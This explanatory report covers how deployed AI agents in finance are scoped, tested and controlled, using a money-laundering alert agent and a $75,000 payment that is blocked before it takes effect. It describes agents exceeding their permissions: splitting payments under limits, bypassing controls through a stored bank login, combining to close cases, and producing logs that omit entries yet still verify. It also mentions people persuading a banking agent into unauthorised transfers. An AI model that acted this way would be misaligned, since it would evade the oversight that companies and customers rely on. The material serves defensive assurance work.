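TrustX for Finance, which the Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced in June, classifies systems by autonomy, authority, reach and persistence. The Profile has no separate axis for persistence, although an agent that runs for months could accumulate errors that an agent handling a single task would not.

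### An example: money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to watch for patterns of transactions that might indicate money laundering. When it raises an alert, an analyst decides whether to close the case or pursue it. Hsu and colleagues' example is an agent that prepares these decisions. It is an illustration, with no test results from a real bank. Its scope is:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| T | T2. The agent works through an alert and recommends an outcome with its reasoning. An analyst must approve before the case gets one. |
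| O | Alerts about retail customers for two patterns, structuring and rapid movement of funds. The setting includes the bank's case system, transaction histories, customer profiles, screening data, guidance on each pattern and filing standard. |
| A+ | Read case data, transaction histories and guidance (A1), analyse them (A2), draft a narrative (A3) and recommend an outcome (A4). |
| A− | Make a regulatory filing, close or otherwise decide a case, notify a customer, freeze an account, contact a third party, or share customer data outside the case. |
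| C | Analyst approval before any outcome, read-only access to customer data, and a record that preserves the evidence. |

Structuring means splitting a large sum into deposits small enough to fall below a reporting threshold. The claim does not cover alerts about trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion or complex shell companies. It also does not cover other jurisdictions or any looser set of controls, and it lasts at most one month.

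The Profile adds four floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. The agent must not attempt a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact, and it must not invent facts in a narrative. It must also meet a set threshold for recognising the edge of its domain, and its handling of customer data must be verified. Hsu and colleagues call the ban on invented facts the hard safety floor for this domain. One reason to be strict is that a convincing but false narrative may lead an analyst to approve the wrong outcome in good faith.

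An alert might concern several cash deposits just under the reporting threshold. The agent stays within its scope if it reads the customer's history, adds up the deposits, drafts a narrative and recommends that the analyst pursue the case. If it then finds that the money came through a chain of shell companies, the case is outside the domain and the agent should stop or escalate. Continuing would falsify O. The claim about actions is false if the agent's login would let it close the case, even if it never tries. If the agent tries to freeze the account, it has attempted a prohibited action even if the software blocks it. C is false if the evidence record is switched off.

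The example also has a small gap, because adding a case note (class A5) is in neither the permitted nor the prohibited list. If the agent can save its narrative in the case file, its credentials allow an action outside A+, and the claim fails because of an action the bank may never have considered. The bank would need either to add A5 to A+ or to have the agent keep its drafts somewhere else.

### What changes if the agent may close cases

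Suppose the bank later lets the agent close low-risk alerts without an analyst. Closing a case is class A6, so A6 moves from the prohibited set to the permitted one. The old claim no longer applies, because it describes an agent that is prohibited from closing cases.

Although the agent was already recommending which cases to close, removing the analysts' review can let more of its mistakes take effect. Suppose that in 1,000 test alerts the agent gave 20 wrong recommendations, all to close cases that deserved a closer look, and that analysts caught 15 of them. Only five suspicious cases were wrongly closed. Without the analysts, all 20 would have been closed, four times as many, and nobody would have had much reason to reopen them. The agent's accuracy would still be 98%.

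Three other parts of the claim change. The tier becomes T3, which Hsu and colleagues illustrate with a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts. The control envelope no longer includes the analyst's approval for these cases. The floor against attempting to close a case must be removed, since otherwise the agent would fail the first time it did its new job.

The old tests cannot fill the gap because, under the old claim, any attempt to close a case counted as a failure, so a passing record contains no closures. The bank would need new tests of which cases the agent closes, whether it escalates the doubtful ones and whether staff can reopen a case. Some earlier results would still be useful, such as those on whether the agent invents facts. Hsu and colleagues say that adding a higher-consequence action class ordinarily voids a Profile, but they don't specify which changes need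 a full new evaluation and which need only some retesting.

The bank could make a smaller change and let the agent close a case only after an analyst has approved. The deployment might then stay at T2. A tester would still have to try to make the agent close a case without approval, because its new credentials would make this possible.

### Actions that no single agent may take

An evaluation scoped to individual agents can miss what several agents do together. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, and none of them could carry out the whole action alone.

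The same thing could happen with the alerts. Suppose the first agent can recommend closing a case but cannot close one. A second agent, which tidies up the case system, closes every case with that recommendation but cannot judge cases itself. Together they close cases on software's judgement alone, which the bank has forbidden.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, sets out the logic. Let u₁ be the ability to recommend closure, u₂ the ability to close cases with a recommendation, and f the forbidden result. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Write cl(X) for everything that an agent or group can reach if it starts with the abilities in X. Then

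cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Two agents can each pass a check alone but fail it together. Spera acknowledges that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades, but claims to offer a new formal treatment for AI agents, including a method for computing everything that a set of abilities can reach. The method is the subject of a provisional patent. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% involved a step that needed several abilities at once. This shows that combinations often matter, but it does not measure how many tasks are unsafe.

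*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves that two agents can each be safe on every input while the system they form is not. It treats a complete system of agents as one bigger agent, which suggests that evaluators could draw the boundary around the whole system and test that. Hsu and colleagues do this by defining the domain of a system of agents to include every agent's domain and the messages, tasks and credentials that pass between them. The Profile records the combined action as a separate class, along with the points in the chain where a control could stop it.

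In Spera's model, adding an ability never removes another, so if all the agents together cannot reach the forbidden result, no subset can. Testing the whole system therefore covers every smaller group. This does not always hold for real agents. If one of five agents checks the work of the other four, the system may be safe with all five running but unsafe when the checker is down.

Controls can also work on combined output. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which contributions that are acceptable separately add up to a prohibited use. In its controlled experiments, reviewing the combined output cut the rate at which prohibited uses went through from 86% to zero, without any loss of authorised work. The paper counts a system as successful only if it blocks the prohibited uses and completes the authorised ones, so a system that blocks everything fails.

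A single agent can create the same problem over several steps. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" of permissions, domains, conditions that must always hold, and regulatory rules. An agent complies if every step it takes satisfies all of them. The finance agent that splits a payment to stay under its limit could pass at every step, unless a rule covers the running total.

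### How CAGE-1 sets its boundary

CAGE-1 also starts with scope. The evaluator first defines the agent's supported and prohibited tasks, the data and tools it can reach, its users, its business owner, the systems it depends on and its risk classification. Sure warns that a vague boundary "creates evaluation failure". The evaluator then lists the controls the agent needs. Together, these two steps cover roughly the same things as O, A+, A− and C. The agent's degree of independence is considered later, in a scale of readiness for deployment.

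Two documents record most of this. The Agent System Card describes the agent, and the Authority Matrix sets out what each user, role and agent may do, including approval thresholds. The matrix can show, for example, that an agent may submit a payment for a finance director but not for a clerk. The Profile's action sets do not capture this difference, because A+ is one set for the whole deployment. In a Profile, the bank would have to express it through the control envelope.

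The Profile's advantage is its fixed vocabulary. Under CAGE-1, one company could write that its agent "handles refunds" and another that its agent "assists with returns", and a reader could not tell whether either agent moves money. Under the Profile, both companies would have to say whether A9 is permitted. Hsu and colleagues still need to show that different institutions would classify the same agent the same way, which their first proposed trial would test.

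Sure's rule that low-consequence agents need less evidence doesn't include a scale for classifying risk or specify amounts of evidence. Other frameworks adjust the evidence required on a different basis. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, for example, requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark as autonomy increases. If the agent that summarises public help pages ran unsupervised, it would need little evidence under Sure's rule but perhaps a lot under the autonomy rule. Sure's rule seems better for this agent, because its mistakes would do little harm. The rule works less well if the evaluator has underestimated the consequences, because lighter testing makes that error harder to discover.

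CAGE-1 is meant for enterprises, where agents deal with identity systems, policies, approvals and audits. Sure suggests that a lightweight consumer assistant or a research prototype may not need all of CAGE-1's documents. That is sensible for most such tools, but the evidence an agent needs depends more on what it can reach than on whether a company runs it. The assistant in the gym story was personal, yet it caused another member to lose a place on the waiting list.

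### What the Profile leaves out

The Profile does not cover fairness, explainability, data governance, compliance or the adequacy of cybersecurity. Hsu and colleagues leave these subjects to other frameworks, although evidence from a Profile may be relevant to them. They have their own specialists and laws, and leaving them out keeps the Profile's claim narrow enough to test.

But this scope leaves out a lot. The alert agent could meet every floor and still recommend investigating customers with foreign names twice as often as others with the same transactions. The reasons it gives could have little to do with how it reached its recommendation. An attacker could also steal customer data through a weakness in the bank's systems, a risk that Hsu and colleagues explicitly exclude when they grade the act of reading data.

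A reader could easily miss this, partly because the Profile covers parts of the excluded subjects. One of the alert agent's floors covers how it handles customer data. The listed controls include encryption, access logs and restrictions on network traffic, and the proposed tests include hidden instructions in outside material. A risk committee member who sees these entries might reasonably conclude that someone has judged the agent secure.

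Hsu and colleagues try to keep readers from reading too much into a Profile. Every Profile must state what is out of scope, and one without shared benchmark results must state that its results apply only to its own environment. However, the out-of-scope statement has to cover only excluded domains, actions, controls and users. It does not have to mention fairness or the other excluded subjects, and the statement in the alert example does not mention them. An issuer could put them in a separate section on limitations, but the list of minimum contents does not specifically require this.

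Hsu and colleagues want banks to show Profiles to customers and business partners so that these readers accept the bank's agents more readily. This use makes a misreading more likely, because many of them will see the word "reliable" and skip the rest. MLCommons itself warns that any moderately advanced agent with a natural interface could in theory fail across the whole range of AI risks, whatever its purpose. It gives the example of a personal finance system that designs a virus when somebody asks it to.

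A simple improvement would be to list the five excluded subjects at the top of every Profile, each with either a pointer to the evidence or the words "not assessed". MLCommons could then test versions with and without this list by asking members of bank risk committees whether the agent treats customers fairly. The correct answer would be that they can't tell from the Profile.

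## How can control over an action be tested before the action takes effect?

An organisation that has written down what its agent may do still needs to know whether anything enforces those limits. Testers can find out without waiting for the agent to misbehave, by submitting a forbidden action and checking whether it takes effect.

### Why a log is not enough

Suppose a finance agent pays a vendor $75,000 without the approval that company policy requires. A tamper-proof log would be excellent evidence of the breach, but it would not have prevented the payment.

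Sure argues that logs, dashboards and records of human review can prove what happened but do not by themselves prove that an invalid action would have been stopped in time. Even a permission check is not enough if it runs in the wrong place. For example, an IT agent might pass a check when it logs in to an automation tool, then restart a live system because the tool lets any logged-in user do so.

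The evaluator looks for the enforcement point, the place in the software where the company can still block an action, change it or send it for approval. In Sure's design, a "tool broker" between the agent and its tools classifies each action the agent requests and checks its details, while other services supply identities, policies and approvals. The evaluator traces the action's route from the agent to the payment system, the access directory or the customer, and asks whether every check happens before the action gets there.

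Blocking and record-keeping support each other. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that software which evaluates an action before it runs can also write a structured record of the action, the policy check and the result, whether it allows or blocks the action.

### The $75,000 payment, step by step

Prebind Assurance requires proof before an action takes effect. Sure divides this proof into seven elements and illustrates them with the $75,000 payment. The person requesting it has logged in properly and may create payment requests. The vendor is registered, the company has the vendor's bank details on file, and the agent's memory shows an earlier payment to the same vendor. Policy requires a finance approver's consent for payments above $50,000, but nobody has given it.

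1. **Attempted action.** The evaluator establishes what the agent is trying to do. Here it is submitting a payment, which is more than answering a question about one. The best evidence is the tool call itself, because the agent's own description of it could be wrong.
2. **Standing.** This is Sure's word for the authority that a user, agent or approver holds at a given moment. The requester has standing to create the payment but not to approve it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) explains why an ordinary log cannot settle this: it records that somebody used an authority, but not whether that authority was still valid at that instant.
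3. **Condition.** The control checks the rule and the facts the rule depends on. The amount is above $50,000 and there is no approval, so the condition fails. The earlier payment makes no difference.
4. **Outcome.** The control can admit the action, hold it, narrow it, escalate it, refuse it, quarantine it or mark it "no-bind", which means that it exists but has no effect. Here the control refuses to execute the payment, holds it and escalates it to a finance approver.
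5. **Non-effective result.** The agent may already have prepared the payment. The draft can stay in the system, but the evaluator confirms that no instruction has gone to the bank.
6. **Receipt.** A boundary receipt records what the agent attempted, under which authority and policy, and what the control decided. This one holds the requester's identity and role, the policy version, the threshold, the tool, the decision, the time, an identifier for replay and a hash of the request. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes.
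7. **Replay.** The evaluator reruns or reconstructs the decision, under the same conditions or different ones.

A refusal message does not prove that a forbidden action had no effect, though testers could easily treat it as proof. A faulty tool might send the instruction and then report an error, or the agent might try again with another tool. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes tests of an invoice program that check for this. After each attempt, the testers separately count how many times the code that registers invoices has run and look at what the register contains. They also test a permitted operation alongside the forbidden one, because a payment tool that had crashed would block every forbidden payment too.

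In those tests, a script makes the forbidden requests, so testers don't have to wait for a live model to make them. A model may respond differently each time it receives the same request, so testing its judgement takes many trials. But a rule that compares an amount with $50,000 gives the same answer every time, so testers can cover it with a few amounts, such as $49,999, $50,000 and $50,001. They would still need trials with the live agent to learn how often it attempts forbidden payments.

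### Replaying the payment

In Sure's example, the evaluator adds the finance approval and replays the request. The outcome changes from held to admitted, and the receipt links the old refusal to the new admission. Because only the approval has changed, the evaluator can tell that the missing approval stopped the payment.

*Faramesh* (2026), which describes software for authorising agents' actions, gives a similar trace for an email that the control had deferred. The replay defers the email again if the action, policy and system state are the same, but denies it if the policy is stricter or the state has changed. The software has to keep the policy version and state it originally used, because rerunning a decision from March with today's policy would only show how today's policy treats the action.

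Sure's replay shows that an approval lets the payment through, but it does not show that only the right approval does. A tester could vary the conditions further:

| What the tester changes | Expected decision | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hold | The decision depends on something the record does not capture |
| A finance approver approves this payment | Admit | The control also blocks valid payments |
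| The requester approves the payment | Hold | People can approve their own requests |
| The approval names a different bank account | Hold | The approval is not tied to the payment's details |
| The agent reports that an approver said yes in a chat | Hold | The agent can supply its own approval |
| The approval system is offline | Hold | The control lets payments through when it cannot check them |

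The chat case resembles a hypothetical example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026). An agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the company's authorisation server has no matching permission. Zhao treats the email as a breach of a policy that requires a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. For a payment, the permission would name the amount, the vendor and the account. Otherwise somebody could get approval for a genuine invoice and then change where the money goes.

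Sure does not specify whether an admitted replay also sends the payment to the vendor, so testers should disconnect the payment tool before running replays.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes an existing system that intercepts each tool call before it runs, compares it with a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits, and signs a record of the decision. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system, and the main evidence comes from the company's own public contest, in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. The attempts succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, and none of the 879 attempts under a strict policy succeeded.

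The contest shows that persuading the model is useless if separate software refuses the transfer. It shows much less about the $75,000 payment, because the strict policy gave the agent no permissions and a $0 limit, so the software never had to tell a valid transfer from an invalid one. The system also had no working way to send a request to a person for approval, which Sure's example requires.

Uchibeke acknowledges that the system would also miss a split payment because it judges each call separately, but a draft of the next version keeps running totals. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) takes this idea further by defining policies that depend on the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. Under such a policy, the control could allow a first payment of $37,500 and hold the second.

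### Which requirements can be checked this way?

A payment limit suits this kind of test unusually well. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a way to decide which other requirements do. Their paper draws together 24 sources on evaluating and governing agents. They find that the sources explain how to judge outcomes and what organisations should require, but rarely where a requirement attaches to a particular action. For each requirement, they ask four questions:

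- **Observability (O):** Can the control see the relevant event before it happens or as it happens?
- **Decidability (D):** Is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- **Timeliness (T):** Can the control intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- **Attestability (A):** If enforcement is imperfect, can somebody still reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

Each answer is yes or no. Two rules then place a requirement r:

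runtime candidate(r) ⇐ O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)

assurance-first(r) ⇐ A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r))

Under the first rule, a requirement is a candidate for a check while the agent runs if the first three answers are all yes. Under the second, the organisation should rely mainly on checking afterwards if at least one of those answers is no but the evidence survives. Koch and Wellbrock also describe two other classes of requirement. Some requirements depend on human judgement because people disagree about what they mean. Others belong to the design stage because the control cannot see the relevant facts while the agent runs and nobody can reconstruct them later.

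The table applies the test to four requirements. Koch and Wellbrock classify two of them, an approval threshold and the fair ranking of suppliers. The other two classifications extend their method.

| Requirement | O | D | T | A | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment above $50,000 without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Check before the payment |
| No unfair treatment of suppliers | Partly | No | No | Yes | Human judgement, with later audits |
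| Keep payment records for seven years: deletion by the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Check before the deletion |
| Keep payment records for seven years: accidental loss | No | Yes | No | Yes, if another record survives | Later audit |
| Choose a suitable model vendor | No | No | No | Partly | Design stage |

Software can check a payment limit by comparing the amount in the tool call with the threshold, which takes far less time than a payment. Waiting for a person to approve the payment takes longer, so a limit that is easy to check may still need an emergency procedure for urgent payments.

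**Unfair treatment.** The company can see every ranking the agent produces, but unfairness may be visible only across hundreds of rankings, and people may disagree about whether a pattern is unfair. The company could turn part of the requirement into a rule that software can enforce, for example by hiding the nationality of a supplier's owner from the agent. That rule is weaker than the requirement because a supplier's address might reveal much the same information.

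A control can help retain records by blocking an agent's attempt to delete one too early. It can't intercept a loss that occurs when the company moves its files to new storage, because the agent takes no action. An auditor might discover that loss by comparing the company's records with bank statements. The company can at least make sure that a record exists at the start by having the software store it before a payment goes out. Uchibeke's system stores the log entry after returning its decision, so a crash between those two steps could leave a payment with no entry.

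A check when the agent requests a payment comes too late to control the choice of vendor, because the company made that choice long before. The formal rules are less clear about this case than the prose. If the purchasing file survives, an auditor can reconstruct how the company chose, and under the second rule, the requirement would then go to later audit. The auditor may find that the company ignored its own procedure, but the company still needs to choose well at the start. By contrast, "use only models from approved vendors" passes the first three questions if the software can reliably identify the model.

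Koch and Wellbrock accept that different people might place the same requirement differently, and suggest testing how often they agree. Each yes-or-no answer also depends on an unstated judgement about how much is enough. In their own example, they rate one requirement's attestability as "medium", which the formulas do not allow.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the written rules in three benchmarks to see how many requirements software could enforce. Software could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for customer service agents, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant, or 74% overall. All but five of the enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Such checks are worth having because instructions alone are unreliable. GPT-5, a 2025 model,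 still broke the rules in 20% of runs on the customer service benchmark.

The requirements that software could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of some steps and common sense. For example, one rule forbids an agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so somebody has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could block the compensation tools until the customer types exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back."

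The figure would probably be lower than 74% for ordinary company policies. Hong and colleagues could analyse only rules clear enough to verify, and 85% of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed did not state such rules. For the medical assistant, they had language models write the rules. Companies with vaguer policies would have to rewrite them first, and a rewritten rule may miss part of the original's purpose.

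### What record should an action leave?

Koch and Wellbrock also propose a "minimum action-evidence bundle" for any action that changes something outside the agent. It has seven parts, which overlap considerably with Sure's receipt:

| What a reviewer needs to know | Minimum bundle | CAGE-1 receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and with what authority? | Delegated identity and scope | Identity and standing |
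| Which rule applied, and what did the control decide? | Policy identifier and decision record | Policy, outcome and reason code |
| What facts did the control use? | Reference to the state before the action, such as a budget snapshot | "Evidence", without a fixed format |
| What was the agent about to do? | Proposed action with its full details | The tool and, in the payment example, a hash of the request |
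| Did anyone approve or override the decision? | Outcome of the check and any exception | No separate field in the definition |
| What happened in the outside system? | Purchase-order, message or transaction number | No such number, but Sure's list of artefacts adds the action that did not take effect |
| How can a reviewer trace or replay the decision? | Link to the full trace, with optional proof that the control ran | Replay identifier |

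When the control holds the $75,000 payment, there is no bank transaction to record, so the most useful entry is the prepared but unsent payment. Once the payment has been approved and sent, the transaction number lets a reviewer find it on the bank statement. A company that wants to account for decisions to hold and to approve payments needs both kinds of entry.

The company has to keep the full request as well as its hash. A reviewer can use the hash to check whether a document is the original request, but cannot work out the amount or the bank account from the hash alone.

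Koch and Wellbrock describe a case in which a purchasing agent correctly waits for approval but does not record who gave it or what information the control used. The purchase may be proper, but the company cannot prove it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, addresses this by requiring the approver's identity, decision and time in every receipt for an action that needed approval. It also requires the result of the action, including any errors, so the specification comes closer to combining the two lists.

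### A perfect receipt for the wrong payment

A receipt shows that a control applied a rule to some data. Either the rule or the data could be wrong.

Suppose a finance approver left the company in May, but the staff directory still lists her. In June, somebody uses her login to approve the $75,000 payment. The control finds an approver with the right role, allows the payment and issues a complete receipt. A replay produces the same result because it relies on the same directory. The receipt and replay would be just as convincing if an administrator had typed the threshold as $500,000 instead of $50,000.

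*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure in an experiment with two policy engines, programs that decide whether to allow an action. After permission was withdrawn, both engines denied all the calls they received. The experimenters then cut off updates to one engine, leaving it with out-of-date permissions. That engine allowed all 112 of its calls, and every one took effect, while the other engine denied all 113 calls it received. The experiment ran on a single machine and does not estimate how often this happens in real companies.

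Stronger proof that a check ran does not make the check more accurate. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use protected hardware to prove that a particular safety filter ran before an agent answered. Their system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the proof or the answer. But Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. The system could issue a valid proof for each case the filter missed, and Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety.

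Sure concedes that CAGE-1 is only as good as the controls around it. Where a company has wrong identity data, unclear policies, gaps in its evidence or badly designed tool permissions, the framework "will surface the weakness but cannot correct it by itself". The claim that it will surface every such weakness is somewhat optimistic. A tester would probably notice an ambiguous policy, because they would not know which outcome to expect. But they might miss the former approver unless somebody compared the directory with a list of current staff.

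### Payments that never reach the control

The finance agent might also have a stored login for the bank's website. If it pays the vendor there, the request bypasses the payment tool's control, which therefore issues no receipt, and somebody who reviewed only the receipts would find nothing wrong.

*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) sets out what a company must establish before it can claim that an agent has no way around a control. For an action a, there must be no path p that satisfies all three conditions:

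¬∃p [Reachable(p) ∧ EffectEq(p, a) ∧ BypassesAuth(p, a)]

The agent must not be able to reach any path that achieves an equivalent effect without authorisation. The paper reports no violations in 220 tests of direct access, but the guarantee covers only the paths that the company has mapped. For the vendor payment, the map would need to include the bank's website, scripts the agent can run and other agents it can ask. It might also include the vendor's record, because changing the bank details there could redirect a payment that somebody later approves.

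Comparing the receipts with a record that the agent and its software cannot write, such as the bank statement, can reveal a missing path. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The signatures are valid, but they cover only the entries in the log. The agent might have sent the fourth email by another route, the log might have dropped it, or a person might have used the same account.

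Zhao also proves a general result, assuming that the independent records are accurate. A single unapproved payment refutes the claim that every payment had approval, provided the approval records are complete. The agent's own records can never establish the claim, however many there are, because they would look the same if the agent had made another payment without recording it.

Real agent software can produce a false log that still passes verification. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's software omit or invent log entries in 28 runs. The log had a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later changes can be detected. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the log was already false when the software wrote it. In a separate test, comparing logs with an independent record detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised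 no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

Independent records can also help show that the check came before the payment, which is the central claim of Prebind Assurance. *CATP* (2026), which describes a system of signed authorisation receipts, acknowledges that a receipt cannot independently prove the order of the host computer's actions or that the host was honest. Software could send the payment first, then write an approval with an earlier timestamp. If the approval system and the bank each record their own times, a reviewer can compare them.

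A bank statement shows an unauthorised payment only after the money has gone. To find out earlier whether an agent could make one, a tester can use the agent's permissions in a test copy of the company's systems and try to pay the vendor without the payment tool. If the payment goes through, the $50,000 limit applies only to agents that use the tool.

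## Which duties belong to the agent platform and which to a separate assurance layer?

The $50,000 payment limit belongs in the agent platform, because only software in the path of a payment can stop it. Checking that agents cannot get around the limit is a job for the assurance layer, which consists of the people, tests and records used to check controls. The two jobs are hard to keep separate in practice, because the people who check a control usually start from records that the platform wrote.

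### One control plane above every platform

A large company may run its support agents on Amazon's cloud, its office assistants on Microsoft's and its data agents on Google's. If the company lowers its refund limit, somebody has to change the rule on each platform, and any platform they forget will keep the old limit.

Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, proposes a shared governance layer to deal with this. AGL-1 is the earlier report on control planes that CAGE-1 builds on. The layer would span all of a company's models, tools and applications, and it has seven domains:

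| Domain | Question | Minimum evidence includes | Likely owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-aware retrieval | May this user or agent retrieve and use this information? | The query, who made it, the sources and the reason for the decision | Identity, data governance and AI platform teams |
| Policy enforcement | Does company policy allow this output, action or tool call? | Policy version, facts checked, decision and time | Risk, legal, compliance and platform engineering |
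| Provenance management | Where did this answer or action come from? | Sources, model, prompt, tool calls and approvals | None listed |
| Memory governance | Should this memory persist, expire or change? | Owner, source, access scope, expiry date and corrections | Data governance, AI platform, privacy and business owners |
| Knowledge integrity monitoring | Is the system using stale or conflicting information? | Freshness date, source authority and conflict warnings | None listed |
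| Agentic execution control | What may the agent do, when does it need approval, and how can someone stop it? | Agent identity, plan, tool calls, approval and result | Platform engineering, security and business application owners |
| Trust observability | Can the company monitor, audit and improve its AI systems? | Inventory coverage, policy violations and incident trends | Reliability engineers, AI platform, risk analytics and business owners |

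Two of the seven domains in Sure's list have no owner, and one of these is provenance, which an investigator would need most after an incident. Platform teams share ownership of the other five. The list includes neither internal audit nor an outside assessor, so the people who run the controls would also produce all the evidence about them.

Sure argues that the big vendors already sell many of the parts. In this June 2026 account, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore includes a gateway and services for running agents, memory, identity and monitoring. Microsoft describes its Agent 365 as a control plane for agents, and gives agents identities through Entra Agent ID. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform has a registry of agents, a gateway, agent identities and policy enforcement. Vendors change such products often, so a company choosing between them should go by the current documentation.

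The hard part is making these products apply one policy. Suppose a company allows refunds of up to $50 per customer per day, and two agents on different platforms each refund $50 to the same customer. Each refund is within the limit according to its own platform's records. The shared layer can stop the second one only if both platforms check the customer's running total with it before they pay. Sure wants governance to sit in the path of each action, but AGL-1 is a reference model that prescribes no policy language or technical design, so it doesn't explain how several vendors' gateways would consult one layer.

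Sure's timetable also has a company introduce access and tool controls for its riskiest workflows in the second month, but start recording policy decisions only in the third. A company that followed this literally would run its controls for weeks without being able to show what was decided. It would be better to start both together.

### One system that enforces and assures

Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, combine enforcement and assurance in one system. AAGATE is a control plane that aims to turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into working software. It runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing many programs across a group of computers. An agent that wants to send a file to an outside service would go through these steps:

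1. The agent puts a request in a queue. It cannot contact the service itself, because network rules block all outgoing traffic except through a component called the Tool-Gateway.
2. The gateway compares the request with lists of permitted actions and limits on how often the agent may act. If the request passes, the gateway carries it out.
3. The gateway writes the full request and response to an audit log, with a hash.
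4. A compliance agent reads the gateway's events and looks for problems such as leaked personal data, partly with fixed rules and partly with a language model. Another program compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern.
5. If these checks raise an alarm, an orchestrator chooses a response, such as tracking the problem, alerting staff or quarantining the agent. For a critical alarm from a monitor, it cuts off all the agent's outgoing traffic.
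6. Every hour, another service hashes the logs and publishes a zero-knowledge proof on a blockchain. Such a proof lets outsiders confirm a statement without seeing the data behind it. Here the statement is that incidents have stayed within a set budget.

High-risk agents also have a "shadow monitor", which uses a different model to re-evaluate the agent's planned actions. Huang and colleagues describe this as a check before execution, but the gateway steps they list do not include waiting for the monitor's result, so a fast action might finish before the monitor flags it.

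This design allows a faster response because an alarm goes straight to software that can cut the agent off. An auditor who reads the same log at the end of the quarter can only report damage that has already happened.

Most of the checks depend on what the gateway reports, which is a weakness. If a fault made the gateway send a file without logging it, the compliance agent would have no event to examine, and the hourly proof could still pass verification because it covers only logged incidents. Huang and colleagues list log tampering as a threat to their system. The compliance agent also uses the same language model as the agent that plans the work, so a flaw in that model could cause both a bad plan and its approval. The shadow monitor uses a separate model, which helps, but it still reports to the same orchestrator.

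The division of responsibilities has a similar problem. In one of the paper's tables, an executive is accountable for the thresholds that trigger the kill switch, but the orchestrator, the software that operates the switch, is responsible for the work. Huang and colleagues have published code and screenshots of a first version, but these do not show how many harmful actions it stops.

### Enforcement and proof as separate layers

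Koch and Wellbrock divide the work of controlling and assuring AI agents into four layers. Governance sets out what should happen, such as a rule that only approved vendors may receive orders. Orchestration controls which actions may go ahead, for example by checking the vendor before an order goes out. Evaluation measures what happened, including failures that can go unnoticed when the agent completes its task. Assurance establishes whether the controls worked, by replaying decisions, deliberately introducing faults and examining the records. Koch and Wellbrock also provide a four-part test that helps to decide which requirements software can check before an action.

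Their purchasing agent example shows how one layer can fail while another appears to work. In one variant, the agent uses an outdated vendor record and sends a correct-looking order to a supplier that is no longer approved. An evaluation that measured only task completion would count this as a success. In another variant, a crude rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one the company needs for a legitimate emergency purchase. The rule would still score well if the evaluation counted only blocked violations.

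Koch and Wellbrock do not assign the layers to particular people, and they acknowledge that some requirements span layers. For a replay, the orchestration layer has to capture the data, and the assurance layer checks whether the replay works. The assurance layer therefore cannot replay a decision that the orchestration layer failed to record.

Hsu and colleagues divide the work into five layers and name who stands behind each:

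| Layer | Question | When it operates | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and product evaluation | Does the product perform and behave well on defined tasks? | Before release and at new versions | The developer or vendor, and benchmark bodies |
| Institutional risk governance | Does the institution manage AI risk soundly? | Periodically | The board and senior management, auditors and certifiers |
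| Deployment assurance | What may this deployment do, and how good is the evidence? | At one point in time, until the claim expires or a change voids it | The accountable owner, and an independent assessor at the highest level |
| Identity and authority | Which agent is this, and on whose authority does it act? | At each session or interaction | The issuer of the credential; the party dealing with the agent verifies it |
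| Runtime control | Should this action proceed now? | In real time | The operator's control plane |

The last row lists software, while the other rows list people or organisations. A control plane can't be held accountable for letting a payment through, so an organisation that adopts this scheme should add the name of the person who runs the control plane.

The Profile belongs to the middle layer. It describes and tests the controls but does not apply them. Hsu and colleagues argue that a company needs both the Profile and the control plane, because the Profile cannot stop a payment and outsiders cannot inspect limits that exist only in the control plane.

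### The payment-exceptions agent

The bank agent that sorts out failed payments passes through all five layers. The first two supply the vendor's good test results and the bank's ban on agents moving money on their own. The bank's governance process also requires a human to approve messages to customers.

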